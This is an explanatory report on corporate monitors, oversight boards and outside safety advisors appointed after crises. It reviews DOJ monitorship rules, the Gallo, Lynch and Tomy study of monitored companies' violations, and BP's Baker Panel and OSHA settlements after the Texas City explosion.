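# Do Outside Safety Advisors Appointed After a Crisis Change Company Behavior?

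## Who are the outsiders that companies bring in after a crisis?

After a fatal accident, a public scandal or a criminal charge, a company often brings in outsiders to advise it on safety, check that it obeys the law, or review its decisions. Oil producers, electric utilities, banks and social media platforms have all done this, and AI companies have begun to. These outsiders' powers vary widely. Some can report the company to a prosecutor who can still pursue a criminal charge against it, while others can only write to the chief executive, who doesn't have to reply.

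Titles are a poor guide to an outsider's role. *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008), a memo that still underlies US Justice Department policy, notes that settlements use several names for monitors, including "consultants" and "experts." It is safer to ask who appoints the outsider, who pays them, who receives the findings, and whether the company has to act on those findings.

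### Six roles

An outside advisor is a person or panel from outside the company that gives advice the company is free to reject, however eminent the advisor. The company also writes the advisor's mandate, which states what the advisor may examine, for how long, and with what powers.

A monitor is an outsider whom a settlement, a court or a regulator requires a company to accept. The monitor checks compliance and reports back to that authority. *Compliance Monitors* (2021), a presentation by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists seven bodies that impose monitors, including the Justice Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the World Bank. Courts also appoint monitors, as a federal court did when it chose the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple after a 2013 judgment against the company over e-books. Bromwich reported to the court on the first six months in *Report of the External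 Compliance Monitor* (2014). Under Morford's principles, a monitor is neither an agent of the government nor the company's lawyer, so the company cannot get legal advice from the monitor.

An oversight board is a standing outside body that reviews a company's decisions. Some boards can make decisions that bind the company, but only on defined matters. The Oversight Board that Facebook set up, for example, can order the company to restore a post but can only recommend changes to the rule used to remove it.

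Independent directors sit on the company's board but have no job at the company and no substantial business with it. They are the least "outside" of the six roles because they owe their duties to the company, but they are the only ones with a vote on who runs it. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the company meets a standard that somebody else wrote, such as accounting rules or a safety code. This role is narrower than an advisor's because an auditor has no duty to ask whether the standard is any good. The newest role is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to some internal systems and staff, on terms the assessor and the company negotiate.

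| Role | Who appoints | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Does the outsider's word bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisor | The company | The company | Management or the directors | No |
| Monitor | The company and the authority between them, or a court | The company | The authority and the company | Not by itself, but the authority can penalise a refusal |
| Oversight board | The company, at least at first | The company, sometimes through a trust | The company and usually the public | Only on matters that its charter defines |
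| Independent director | Shareholders, usually from the existing board's nominees | The company | The full board | Yes, as one vote among several |
| Auditor | Usually a committee of directors | The company | Shareholders, a regulator or management | No, though a bad opinion can be costly |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, by contract | The company, a donor or the evaluator | The company, and the public as far as the contract allows | No |

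The company pays the outsider in almost every row of the table, so access and leverage distinguish the roles better than payment does. Access means the documents, systems, sites and employees that the outsider can reach without asking the company's permission each time. Leverage means the consequences the company faces if it ignores the outsider. An embedded evaluator may have a lot of access but almost no leverage. A monitor normally has both, with the leverage coming from the legal instrument behind the appointment.

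### The agreements behind a monitor

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a formal charge in court but hold it back while the company meets set conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge, and the parties keep the agreement between themselves rather than filing it in court. Under either agreement, a company that meets the conditions for the full term avoids conviction, and one that breaks them can be prosecuted. A monitor can also come with a guilty plea, in which case the company has a conviction regardless of what it does afterward. Guilty pleas are common. Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counted 21 corporate cases that ended in guilty pleas in 2025, against five that ended in declinations, in which prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

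*The Corporate Monitor* (Khanna and Dickinson, 2007) traces the practice of giving outsiders a court's authority back to the special masters who assisted English chancery judges in the early sixteenth century. It dates the modern version to 1994, when the brokerage Prudential Securities accepted an independent expert as part of a deferred prosecution. Such agreements can appeal to the government because corporate trials are slow and expensive, and to the company because a charge can severely damage its reputation even before a verdict.

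Khanna and Dickinson also examined 25 of these agreements. Terms were usually one to three years, and about half the agreements could be extended in some way. Most of the monitors whose backgrounds they could establish were former judges, prosecutors or lawyers from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Roughly a third of the agreements gave the monitor broad powers. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, for example, dismissed both its chief executive and its general counsel on its monitor's recommendation. Interviews suggested that companies conceded so much partly because they negotiated the monitor's terms last, after the charges, the fine and whether they could have an agreement at all. Vague mandates led to later disputes about the extent of the monitor's authority.

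Justice Department policy has since moved towards fewer and narrower monitorships. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told prosecutors to consider how likely a serious crime is to recur, whether an existing regulator could oversee the company instead, how good the company's compliance program is, and whether the company can test that program itself. Under a March 2026 policy, the department will not require a monitor for any company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

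### How a monitorship runs

Under Galeotti's procedure, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Each candidate certifies that they have no relationship with the company and have not worked for it in the past two years, and the company certifies that it will not hire the monitor for two years after the job ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one to a standing committee, and the Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision. The monitor's hourly rates are capped, and the government approves a cost estimate before each phase of the work.

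The U.S. Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2024) settled charges that the American arm of a Canadian bank had let money launderers use its accounts. The bank admitted that its automated system had checked only about 8% of its transaction volume, and that three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through the bank. It agreed to an outside monitor for three years.

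The monitor begins with a written work plan, which sets out what the first review will cover and which documents the bank must supply. The bank and the prosecutors comment on the plan, and the prosecutors settle any disagreement between the bank and the monitor. During the review, the monitor reads policies, watches procedures in operation, interviews staff and tests the controls. The monitor is expected to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk and does not have to look at everything. The bank must give access to any information, records, facilities and employees the monitor reasonably requests, except legally privileged material. If the bank withholds something without good cause, the monitor tells the prosecutors immediately. The monitor also reports signs of new misconduct to them, and should bypass the bank when, for instance, senior management is involved.

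Each review ends in a report with recommendations. The contract requires the bank to adopt every recommendation by a deadline unless it objects in writing that the measure is unlawful, impractical, too expensive, too burdensome or otherwise inadvisable, and proposes an alternative that would achieve the same purpose. If the bank and the monitor cannot agree, they go to the prosecutors, and the bank need not act on the disputed point until the prosecutors decide. The monitor therefore cannot strictly order anything, but the bank listens because the prosecutors may weigh a refusal when they judge whether it has kept the agreement.

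Two follow-up reviews repeat the cycle. If every step takes as long as the contract allows, without extensions, the calendar looks like this, in days from the monitor's engagement:

| | Review begins | Report due | Bank must have adopted the recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 120 | 270 | 420 |
| Second review | 450 | 570 | 690 |
| Third review | 720 | 840 | 960 |

As a last step, at least 30 days before the three years end, the monitor must certify whether the bank's compliance programs "are reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations". If the monitor thinks they are not, prosecutors may extend the term or declare the agreement broken. On the slowest schedule allowed, the first changes may come 14 months after the monitor arrives, and the last may have been in place for only about three and a half months when the monitor has to judge them. The public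 will find it hard to check that judgment, because the reports are confidential unless the bank and the monitor agree to release them or prosecutors see a need to.

### Why a company accepts an outsider

A company's reasons for bringing in an outsider are a good guide to how it will behave afterward. Four motives are common, and companies often have more than one.

The plainest motive for cooperating with an outsider is legal compulsion. The Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* quotes a former monitor, Ray, who met very little resistance in two appointments because, he said, the companies knew they would face trial if they failed to satisfy him. A company with this motive should cooperate about as widely as the mandate requires and for about as long as the term lasts, and it should try to end the term early. When the Justice Department reviewed its monitorships in spring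 2025, companies were pressing it to remove their monitors, according to a source in *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* (Prentice and Lynch, 2025). The monitorship of Glencore, a commodities company, had already ended early at the department's own request. *US to keep monitors in place for TD Bank, Balfour Beatty* (Lynch and Prentice, 2025) reported that TD Bank kept its monitor.

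Sometimes a company brings in outsiders because it does not know how to fix the problem. An operator whose own engineers failed to foresee an explosion, for example, has good reason to want other engineers. Such a company would probably give the outsiders generous access, volunteer awkward questions, and make changes without publicizing them. The arrangement is weakest when the advice extends beyond the technical problem to budgets or management, where the company did not expect to be advised.

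A company that appoints an outsider to repair its reputation is addressing customers, investors and the press. It therefore has an incentive to choose someone famous over someone with relevant expertise, and to publicise the appointment. It will probably adopt cheap, visible recommendations quickly and neglect expensive ones as attention fades. It has little reason to give the outsider access to anything embarrassing.

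The remaining motive is to delay or avoid something stricter, such as a new law, a tougher regulator or a monitor. Official policy can encourage this. Galeotti told prosecutors to consider whether a company's voluntary hiring of consultants, auditors and other experts "obviates the need for a monitor", which gives companies under investigation a reason to choose their own outsider before the government imposes one. The hired experts may still do excellent work. But if a company has this motive, its effort will probably peak around the date of the decision it hopes to influence, and the outsider's position will probably weaken once the threat has passed.

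Companies' motives for bringing in outsiders are hard to tell apart in the first months, when every company promises full cooperation. They become easier to distinguish later, when a company has to decide whether to follow an expensive recommendation and no prosecutor, legislator or journalist is watching.

### Four levels of evidence

Companies, monitors and journalists often report that an outsider "worked" without saying what they mean. Ford and Hess (2009) complained that the American debate over monitors lacked research into whether monitorships achieve their goals. Success is hard to judge partly because it can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the one before.

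The weakest evidence is adopted advice, where the company says that it has accepted or carried out a recommendation. A figure such as "47 of 50 recommendations implemented" falls into this category if the company did the counting. So does the certificate that TD Bank's chief executives must sign at the end of their agreement, although it is stronger evidence than a press release because false statements in it could expose them to prosecution.

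The next level is changed practice, where evidence other than the company's own word shows that people there do the work differently. This evidence can come from inspection records, internal logs, staff interviews and an outsider's tests. A monitor's certification shows changed practice at best, because it covers the design and operation of a compliance program, and a bank can run a respectable program while criminals find ways around it.

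A better outcome means fewer violations, accidents or harms than would have occurred without the outsider. This is hard to measure because companies bring in outsiders after unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by better ones whoever is hired. Closer scrutiny can also increase the number of problems recorded, since a bank that starts to check all its transactions will find more suspicious ones. A simple before-and-after count can therefore overstate or understate an outsider's effect.

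The strongest level is a lasting effect, an improvement that remains after the outsider has left. It takes years to observe, and by then the company may have new managers or owners, or be in a different business.

A company can adopt safety advice without carrying it out or becoming safer, as a hypothetical case shows. A tank at a chemical storage company overflows and injures four workers. The company hires three retired engineers, who recommend a separate high-level alarm on every tank and a monthly test of each alarm. The company announces that it accepts both recommendations in full, which counts as adopting the advice. Two years later the alarms are in a warehouse, the maintenance logs contain no tests, and the operators still judge the level by eye. The tanks overflow as often as before, so there is no improvement to last after the engineers' contract ends.

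## Do companies with monitors break fewer rules, and does it last?

Companies seem to break somewhat fewer rules while a monitor is there, but most of the improvement probably fades once the monitor leaves. This answer depends heavily on a single study, *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), which examined 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that publicly listed companies signed with the US Justice Department between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. Gallo and colleagues knew of no earlier study that used data to test whether monitors reduce later violations.

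A monitor's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the company would have behaved without one. Random assignment would solve this problem, and economists used it to study pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But prosecutors do not appoint monitors at random, and they tend to choose the worst offenders. Comparing companies with and without monitors would therefore confuse the monitor's effect with the effect of whatever led prosecutors to appoint one.

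### What counted as a violation

Gallo and colleagues took their data on violations from Violation Tracker, a database run by the nonprofit Good Jobs First. It draws on 47 federal agencies and covers cases in which a company paid a penalty. The companies in the study had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019. The average was 46 per company and the median was 20, so a minority of frequent offenders pulled the average up.

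Most of the violations had little to do with the crimes behind the agreements. Employment cases, which include unpaid wages, discrimination and unsafe workplaces, made up 37% of the total, and environmental cases another 25%. Bribery of foreign officials made up about 2%, yet it was the reason for 27 of the 59 monitors. The study therefore often measures whether companies had fewer pollution and workplace fines after getting a monitor meant to stop bribery. Gallo and colleagues defend the broad count by citing the Justice Department's instruction to prosecutors to consider all of a company's past misconduct, whatever its type.

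### Comparing the changes

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that companies with monitors go from four violations a year to three, while similar companies without monitors go from four to three and a half. The monitored companies improved by one violation, but half of that improvement also happened where there was no monitor, so the method credits the monitor with the other half. As a formula:

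effect = (M during − M before) − (C during − C before)

Here M is the average number of violations at monitored companies and C is the average at the comparison companies. Every comparison company had also signed an agreement with prosecutors, so the study can measure the effect of adding a monitor to an agreement but not the effect of the agreement itself.

The method is only valid if the two groups would have followed the same trend without monitors. Nobody can prove that, but Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the agreements. Their full calculation is a regression on 2,987 company-years (one observation per company per year). It adjusts for each company's usual level of violations, anything that affected all companies in a particular year, and features such as size, debt and profitability. It also separates the time between the offense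 and the agreement, the agreement's term (when the monitor is normally on site), and the years after the term ends.

While a monitor was on site, companies had 18% to 25% fewer violations than the comparison predicted, depending on which of the agreement's other conditions the regression controlled for. After the term ended, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Monitored companies had also faced tougher agreements, with larger payments and more required changes to their boards and compliance programs. Gallo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with groups that they had made more alike, in three ways:

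- Coarsened exact matching sorts companies into broad bins and compares those in the same bin. The bins covered company size, the payment, the share of independent directors, whether the company had reported itself, and whether the agreement required changes to the board.
- Entropy balancing keeps nearly all the companies but gives some of the unmonitored ones more weight, until the two groups have similar averages and distributions on the chosen features.
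- Text matching compares the wording of the agreements. After removing the passages about monitors, the researchers scored each pair of agreements from 0 to 1 for similarity. In one version they dropped companies with no close match, and in the other they paired each monitored company with its best available partner.

The table shows the basic estimate from each comparison as a percentage. Each figure is the change in violations at monitored companies relative to the comparison group, measured against the years before the offense ended.

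| Comparison | After the offense, before the agreement | Monitor on site | After the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | −6% | −23% | −9% |
| Coarsened exact matching | −17% | −25% | −13% |
| Entropy balancing | +1% | −27% | −2% |
| Text matching, no close match dropped out | −4% | −18% | −2% |
| Text matching, best partner | −2% | −19% | −1% |

The results in the middle column are fairly consistent, although the two from text matching are significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold. The last column shows a less clear "return to earlier levels." With entropy balancing or text matching, violations fell when the monitor arrived and rose again after the monitor left. With coarsened exact matching, they had already fallen by 17% before the monitor arrived, and about half of the later reduction remained after the monitor left. None of the figures in the last column is statistically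 distinguishable from zero, but the true effect may not be zero. Together, the five comparisons favor a temporary effect but don't rule out a small lasting one.

### How many violations does a monitor prevent?

Gallo and colleagues suggest that a company with a monitor commits about 8 to 12 fewer violations than one without. That is 18% to 25% of 46, the average number of violations per company.

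A reduction of 8 to 12 violations is probably a large overestimate. The average company's 46 violations are spread over 20 years, or about 2.3 a year, while the average monitor stayed for 31 months. That is about six violations during a monitor's stay, and 18% to 25% of six is between one and one and a half. For the median company, with 20 violations in 20 years, the reduction would be about half a violation. These figures are rough, partly because violations may be more frequent than usual around the time of an agreement. But a reduction of 8 to 12 would require the effect to last for the whole 20 years, and the study's main finding is that it does not.

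Gallo and colleagues estimate, from press reports, legal websites and conversations with lawyers, that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average. One reportedly cost $130 million. The monitor's own fees, at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour, would account for $8 million to $11 million of the average, and the rest would go to teams of lawyers, accountants and consultants. If a monitor prevents one or one and a half violations, the company spends $20 million to $50 million to prevent each one. That would be far too much for a routine wage violation but cheap for a large fraud. Gallo and colleagues count each as one violation, and they found no sign that companies paid smaller penalties per violation after their monitors left.

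### Could something else explain the drop?

Prosecutors choose which companies get monitors, so companies with and without them may differ in other ways. A company that reported its own misconduct was about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor, and a company with the largest payments was 33 to 42 points more likely to get one than a company with the smallest. Companies with more independent directors were also less likely to get one. Gallo and colleagues could measure and adjust for all of these differences. But prosecutors also read internal emails and meet the managers, and no database records whether they thought the chief executive was sincere. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), who studied companies' longer-run performance after deferred prosecution agreements, wrote that the reasons for the choice of conditions were unclear.

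Gallo and colleagues reply that the choice is partly arbitrary, because it depends on which administration is in office and which prosecutors have the case. Their results also held when they matched companies on how much their executives had talked about integrity before the agreement. They calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to wipe out the result. That calculation is reassuring only to the extent that the measured differences are the important ones.

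Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad years to be followed by better ones, might also explain the drop in violations. The comparison group accounts for much of this effect, since those companies had been caught too, but perhaps not all of it, because the monitored companies had generally done worse things and so had more room to improve. The best evidence against this explanation is that violations rose again after the monitors left. If the companies had only been returning to normal, their violations should have stayed low.

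Weaker detection is harder to dismiss, and it would produce the same pattern the study found. The database contains only violations that an agency found and penalized. If agencies leave a company alone because they know it has a monitor, its record will look better whether or not its conduct has changed, and will look worse again when the monitor leaves and the agencies return.

To test this, Gallo and colleagues first checked whether monitored companies had escaped other legal action over the original offense. They found that 92% of monitored companies faced a parallel lawsuit or regulatory action, compared with 87% of the others. The researchers then counted inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no statistically significant fall while a monitor was on site.

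The inspection figures are less reassuring than that summary. Among companies that the agency had ever inspected, inspections at monitored companies were about 23% lower than expected during the monitor's stay. That estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant, but it is about as large as the drop in violations it might help explain. But inspections stayed about 20% lower after the monitors left, so a return of the inspectors cannot easily explain the rebound in violations. The check covers only one of the 47 agencies.

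When Gallo and colleagues excluded violations of the same type as the original offense, their results barely changed, so the improvement went beyond the subject the monitor was appointed to examine. Perhaps a monitor makes the whole company more careful. But a monitor appointed because of bribery has little reason to check scaffolding, so it is also possible that other agencies were going easier on monitored companies. A monitor's scrutiny can also raise the number of violations recorded, in which case the true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

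### Did the companies' attitudes change?

A company is supposed to police itself after its monitor leaves. To see whether this happened, Gallo and colleagues analyzed earnings calls, where executives regularly discuss results with investors and analysts. They used only the question-and-answer part, because executives script the opening remarks. They started with "ethics," "compliance" and closely related words, and trained a language model to find other terms that appear in similar contexts. They then scored each company in each year by how often its executives used these words, giving more weight to words that were rare across all the calls.

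By this measure, ethics and compliance "norms" rose by 24% to 28% at monitored companies while the monitor was on site. The estimates for the years after the monitor left are slightly higher, and they lose statistical significance only because they are less precise. They don't really support Gallo and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement disappeared after the monitor left.

The study also includes a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Gallo and colleagues report that monitors reduce violations by improving norms. But the published estimate of this effect is positive, which would mean that monitors slightly increased violations through norms. This part of the study is weak evidence, especially since executives at a company with a monitor may say "compliance" more often because analysts ask them about the monitor.

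The same caution applies to the finding about which monitors had longer-lasting effects. The monitors in the sample had similar backgrounds, with 86% holding a law degree, 72% having worked as prosecutors, and an average of 27 years of legal experience. Ethics scores were higher, and stayed higher after the monitor left, when the monitor had done the job before (as about a quarter had) or stayed longer. Experienced monitors may know which reforms last, and a longer stay may give new habits time to form.

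However, both results are significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers tested about a dozen characteristics, so one could easily have reached that level by chance. Companies that got longer monitorships were also already scoring higher before their agreements began. Neither characteristic was significantly linked to actual violations, but with only 59 monitored companies, the study could easily have missed a link.

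People designing agreements may find the same study's results on board changes more useful. Some agreements required changes to the board of directors, such as a new committee, new reporting duties or more independent directors. After their agreements ended, these companies had 15% to 24% fewer violations than companies without the requirement, and the difference did not depend significantly on whether they had a monitor. Prosecutors didn't assign this requirement at random either, so it may not have caused the improvement. But the board changes at least stay in place after the outsiders leave. Agreements with extra accounting obligations showed an even larger lasting reduction, but most of it had appeared before the agreements were signed.

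### Why might companies go back to their old habits?

Gallo and colleagues suspect that managers give up on compliance because it is expensive. They put the direct cost of a monitorship at about 2% of an average company's net income. They seem to be comparing the total cost of the monitorship with a single year's income, so the annual cost would be less than 1%.

The indirect cost may be larger. After the monitors left, monitored companies applied for about 43% fewer patents than the comparison group. The paper gives the difference as 43 patents, but its calculation uses the logarithm of the patent count, so the figure should be read as a percentage. The estimated market value of the companies' patents fell by 56% relative to the comparison group, and their research spending had already dipped while the monitors were there. Gallo and colleagues think that monitored companies become wary of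 risky projects. All of these results are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and they could also reflect the more serious scandals at monitored companies. On the positive side, executives at monitored companies talked more about product quality in the long run.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when promises to self-regulate led to better compliance at US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

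A company that has just settled a criminal case usually meets only one of these conditions, close surveillance, and the monitor's surveillance ends when the monitor leaves. The company usually has a poor record, and it promised to reform because prosecutors threatened to charge it. If Short and Toffel's results carry over from factories to whole companies, we should expect a rebound unless a regulator keeps watching afterward. The facilities they studied did not have monitors, though, so their results offer an explanation for the pattern but don't confirm it.

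### Do investors trust monitored companies more?

Some researchers have looked at investors' reactions instead of violations. *The Spread of Corporate Misconduct*, a doctoral thesis by Marangoni (2021), includes a study with Igor Goncharov of companies that had faced action for bribery. Marangoni and Goncharov looked at stock market reactions, bank loan terms, dividends, and the cost of capital, which is the return that shareholders and lenders demand to finance a company and should fall if they come to see it as less risky. They concluded that monitors benefit the companies that have them.

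A lower cost of capital does not contradict the finding that violations return. Investors may be responding to a lower risk of prosecution during the agreement, which a monitor can provide without permanently changing the company. Investors also rarely see the monitor's reports, so a lower cost of capital is good evidence that a monitor restores their confidence but only indirect evidence that the company deserves it. Chicago Booth reported, in a summary of an early version of the violations study, that Tomy saw a need for more transparency about monitors. If the reports were published, investors and researchers could check whether the confidence was justified.

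### Is better evidence on the way?

Newer work has not yet answered the question. *Crime and Punishment* examines how settlements without a conviction affect companies' later conduct. Although it appeared after the study of the 193 agreements, it still describes "little empirical evidence" about the effects of different types of settlement. That study could not compare the types because every company in it had settled without a conviction. It also left out monitors that came with guilty pleas, such as the one at TD Bank.

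Researchers who want to repeat the study will find few new cases. The Justice Department's Fraud Section imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building trust from day one*. The department's 2025 policy change may be more useful to them. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025) describes some monitorships that ended early and others that stayed in place. If some companies lost their monitors because of the policy change rather than because they had reformed, researchers could compare their later records with those of companies that kept their monitors. The companies would still not have been chosen at random, because officials presumably ended the monitorships they considered least necessary.

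### Do the results apply to rare, severe accidents?

These findings apply only loosely to safety advisors. The count of violations does include safety matters, such as unsafe workplaces, offshore drilling and pipelines. But none of the 59 monitors was appointed because of an environmental or employment offense, and none was assigned to a utility. Gallo and colleagues removed one company as an outlier, Alpha Natural Resources, which had 3,840 violations. Alpha was a coal producer that had taken over the owner of the Upper Big Branch mine, where an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Removing it was statistically sound, but it was also one of the few companies in the data whose case was about a fatal disaster.

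Even a perfect sample would be too small to show whether monitors prevent major accidents. Fifty-nine monitors staying 31 months each would cover about 152 company-years. If each company had a one in 50 chance of a major accident each year, we would expect about three accidents in that time, or a little over two if monitors prevented a quarter of them. No statistical method could distinguish those results with so few cases. A single company is even less informative. Boeing reached its agreement with prosecutors after two fatal crashes, and two events are too few to show a meaningful trend.

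A monitor could also reduce everyday violations without making a disaster less likely. Training, checklists and closer supervision reduce fines for missing paperwork and unpaid overtime. Preventing an explosion may depend on whether an engineer can stop a profitable operation, or on whether anyone has noticed that two separate safeguards rely on the same valve. A lawyer who is skilled at reducing everyday violations may be little help with these problems. To learn whether outsiders prevent major accidents, researchers would need to count more frequent events, such as gas leaks, failed equipment tests or near misses, and then show separately that reducing these also reduces disasters.

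## What did outside safety experts change at BP and Pacific Gas and Electric?

Outside experts probably made BP's American refineries safer, but slowly and incompletely. At Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, a court-appointed monitor found serious problems but could not stop the company's power lines from starting deadly fires. At both companies, the next disaster happened in a part of the business that nobody had originally asked the outsiders to examine.

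### The Texas City explosion and the Baker Panel

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent stack. The vapor ignited, killing fifteen contractors, many of them in temporary offices nearby, and injuring at least 170 other people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone for them, eventually blamed failings at every level of the company.

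The agency urged BP to appoint an independent panel in August 2005, after two more serious incidents at the refinery and before its own investigation had ended. BP agreed the same day. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired the 11-member BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel. Three of its members were former politicians, but most of the others knew hazardous industries well. They included a former head of safety at the chemical company DuPont, a union official who monitored refinery safety nationwide, and a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program.

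The outside advisory panel's mandate covered BP's safety oversight and safety culture at five US refineries: Texas City, Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame for past events or repeat the investigation of the explosion.

BP paid for the work and gave the panel wide access. Over about 15 months, panel members and staff visited all five refineries, held public meetings in nearby towns, interviewed workers and executives, surveyed the workforce, and read company documents. Technical consultants reviewed each plant. BP could correct factual errors in the draft, but the panel controlled the final text. The panel's leverage came almost entirely from publicity, because BP had publicly promised to act promptly on whatever it recommended.

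The panel concentrated on process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control. It depends on things like sound pipes, working alarms, tested relief valves and operators who understand the plant. Personal safety covers slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker at a time. A refinery can be good at one and bad at the other, because handrails and hard hats reduce injuries in an ordinary year but don't prevent the failure of a corroded pipe, which could kill 20 people.

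BP had made progress on personal safety, and its managers took the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was also under control. The panel found that this gave them "a false sense of confidence". The company did collect some figures relevant to the risk of a major accident, but it combined them as they moved up the hierarchy, so the formal reports that reached the head of the refining business did not show how individual refineries were doing.

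The panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, not only at Texas City. Audits repeatedly found the same faults, most clearly overdue inspection and testing of equipment. Cherry Point had an open and trusting culture, but Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. The panel thought Texas City and Whiting were improving but reported no such improvement at Toledo.

Most of the panel's ten recommendations were about management. The panel said BP should have one system for managing process risks, train everyone up to senior executives in process safety, measure it properly, and hold managers responsible for it. The panel had reason to doubt that BP would follow through, because the company had not fully applied the lessons of accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. In its ninth recommendation, the panel therefore asked BP's directors to engage an independent monitor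 for at least five years and to report publicly on progress.

### What did BP fix at its refineries?

BP accepted that recommendation. In May 2007 it announced that the independent expert would be L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips refining executive who had sat on the Baker Panel (BP, 2007). Wilson therefore knew the refineries and the reasoning behind each recommendation, but he was also judging the progress of a program he had helped design.

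According to BP's annual report for 2011, Wilson visited the refineries repeatedly and spoke in person to the directors' safety committee at least four times a year. The committee approved his work plan. He could not give orders to refinery managers, but he could tell the directors, without going through the executives, what the managers had not done. BP also published his full annual reports on its website, where the public could read about it later.

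Wilson's 2008 report credited BP with "substantial progress", according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog that quoted the *Houston Chronicle*. Much of the progress consisted of plans, internal audits, training programs, and new groups of managers to oversee them. These first steps were necessary, but they are better evidence that BP adopted advice than that its refineries became safer. Wilson also reported that overtime was still high enough to affect how well people worked, despite a new policy on fatigue, that some safety problems were not reaching senior managers, and that support staff outside the refineries needed clearer roles.

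By the end of 2011 Wilson had seen further improvement at every visit, although the pace had slowed. He thought some recommendations could never be finished because they called for continuous work.

Another outside reviewer had a narrower job at the Texas City refinery. In September 2005 BP settled with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, for $21 million. The settlement required an independent auditor to examine process safety there and BP to carry out every feasible recommendation. According to OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet*, the auditor reported in June 2006 and BP had until September 22, 2009, to finish.

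OSHA (2010) agreed that BP had completed about 660 of the required actions, including shutting down the unit that exploded and correcting more than 300 process safety, electrical and other deficiencies. But there were signs well before the deadline that it would not finish. Zeveloff (2008) reported in July that an expert had concluded the refinery still did not meet federal process safety rules or the terms of the settlement. Claims Journal (2009) reported in September that an OSHA letter listed overdue work, including 138 checks of pipe thickness, which show whether corrosion has thinned a pipe enough for it to leak or burst. The Baker Panel had singled out the same kind of lapse more than two years earlier.

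In October 2009 OSHA proposed fining BP $87.4 million. About $56.7 million was for 270 hazards that BP had promised to correct but had not, and the rest was for 439 new violations that OSHA considered willful. BP's refinery manager replied that the company believed it was in full compliance (Oil & Gas Journal, *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath*). OSHA then found that it had counted 29 of the 270 hazards twice and cut the $56.7 million penalty to $50.6 million. In 2010 BP agreed to pay the full $50.6 million, the largest fine any employer had paid OSHA.

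Wilson saw steady progress while OSHA found hundreds of uncorrected hazards because they were measuring different things. Wilson judged whether BP was building the management systems that the panel wanted at five refineries. OSHA's inspectors spent about five months at one refinery, checking individual pieces of equipment against a list of promises. The U.S. Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, said that BP had improved the plant but had still failed to correct a number of items. A company can truthfully report that it has a new inspection system while the inspections are late, so OSHA's measure is more useful to people who work near the equipment.

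The accident record at Texas City is too small to show whether BP had become better at preventing explosions. Four workers died there between July 2006 and October 2008. A lift crushed one, another was electrocuted while working on a light circuit, and a loader pinned a third. The fourth died when the top blew off a pressure vessel, and only that death led to process safety citations. The other three deaths show that the refinery remained a dangerous place to work, but they mostly involved personal safety, which the Baker Panel had left aside.

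OSHA's next agreement with BP, in 2010, had stronger enforcement. According to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*, the government could enforce it in a federal appeals court, and OSHA could end it if BP did not act in good faith. Union representatives from the refinery attended the meetings. A named BP vice president had to take OSHA's concerns to the directors as soon as possible and bring back their response, so OSHA no longer depended on the refinery's managers to reach the directors.

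BP said it had spent more than $1 billion on safety and infrastructure at Texas City between 2005 and 2009, and had set aside another $500 million for the 2010 agreement. It also said independent experts and OSHA had verified the work under that agreement. In 2012 it paid $13 million to settle all but 30 of the 439 newer citations. This is good evidence that BP changed its practices, but not all of the change can be credited to the Baker Panel and Wilson. Before the explosion, OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*. In about four years after the explosion, OSHA inspected the refinery 17 times.

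### A disaster outside the mandate

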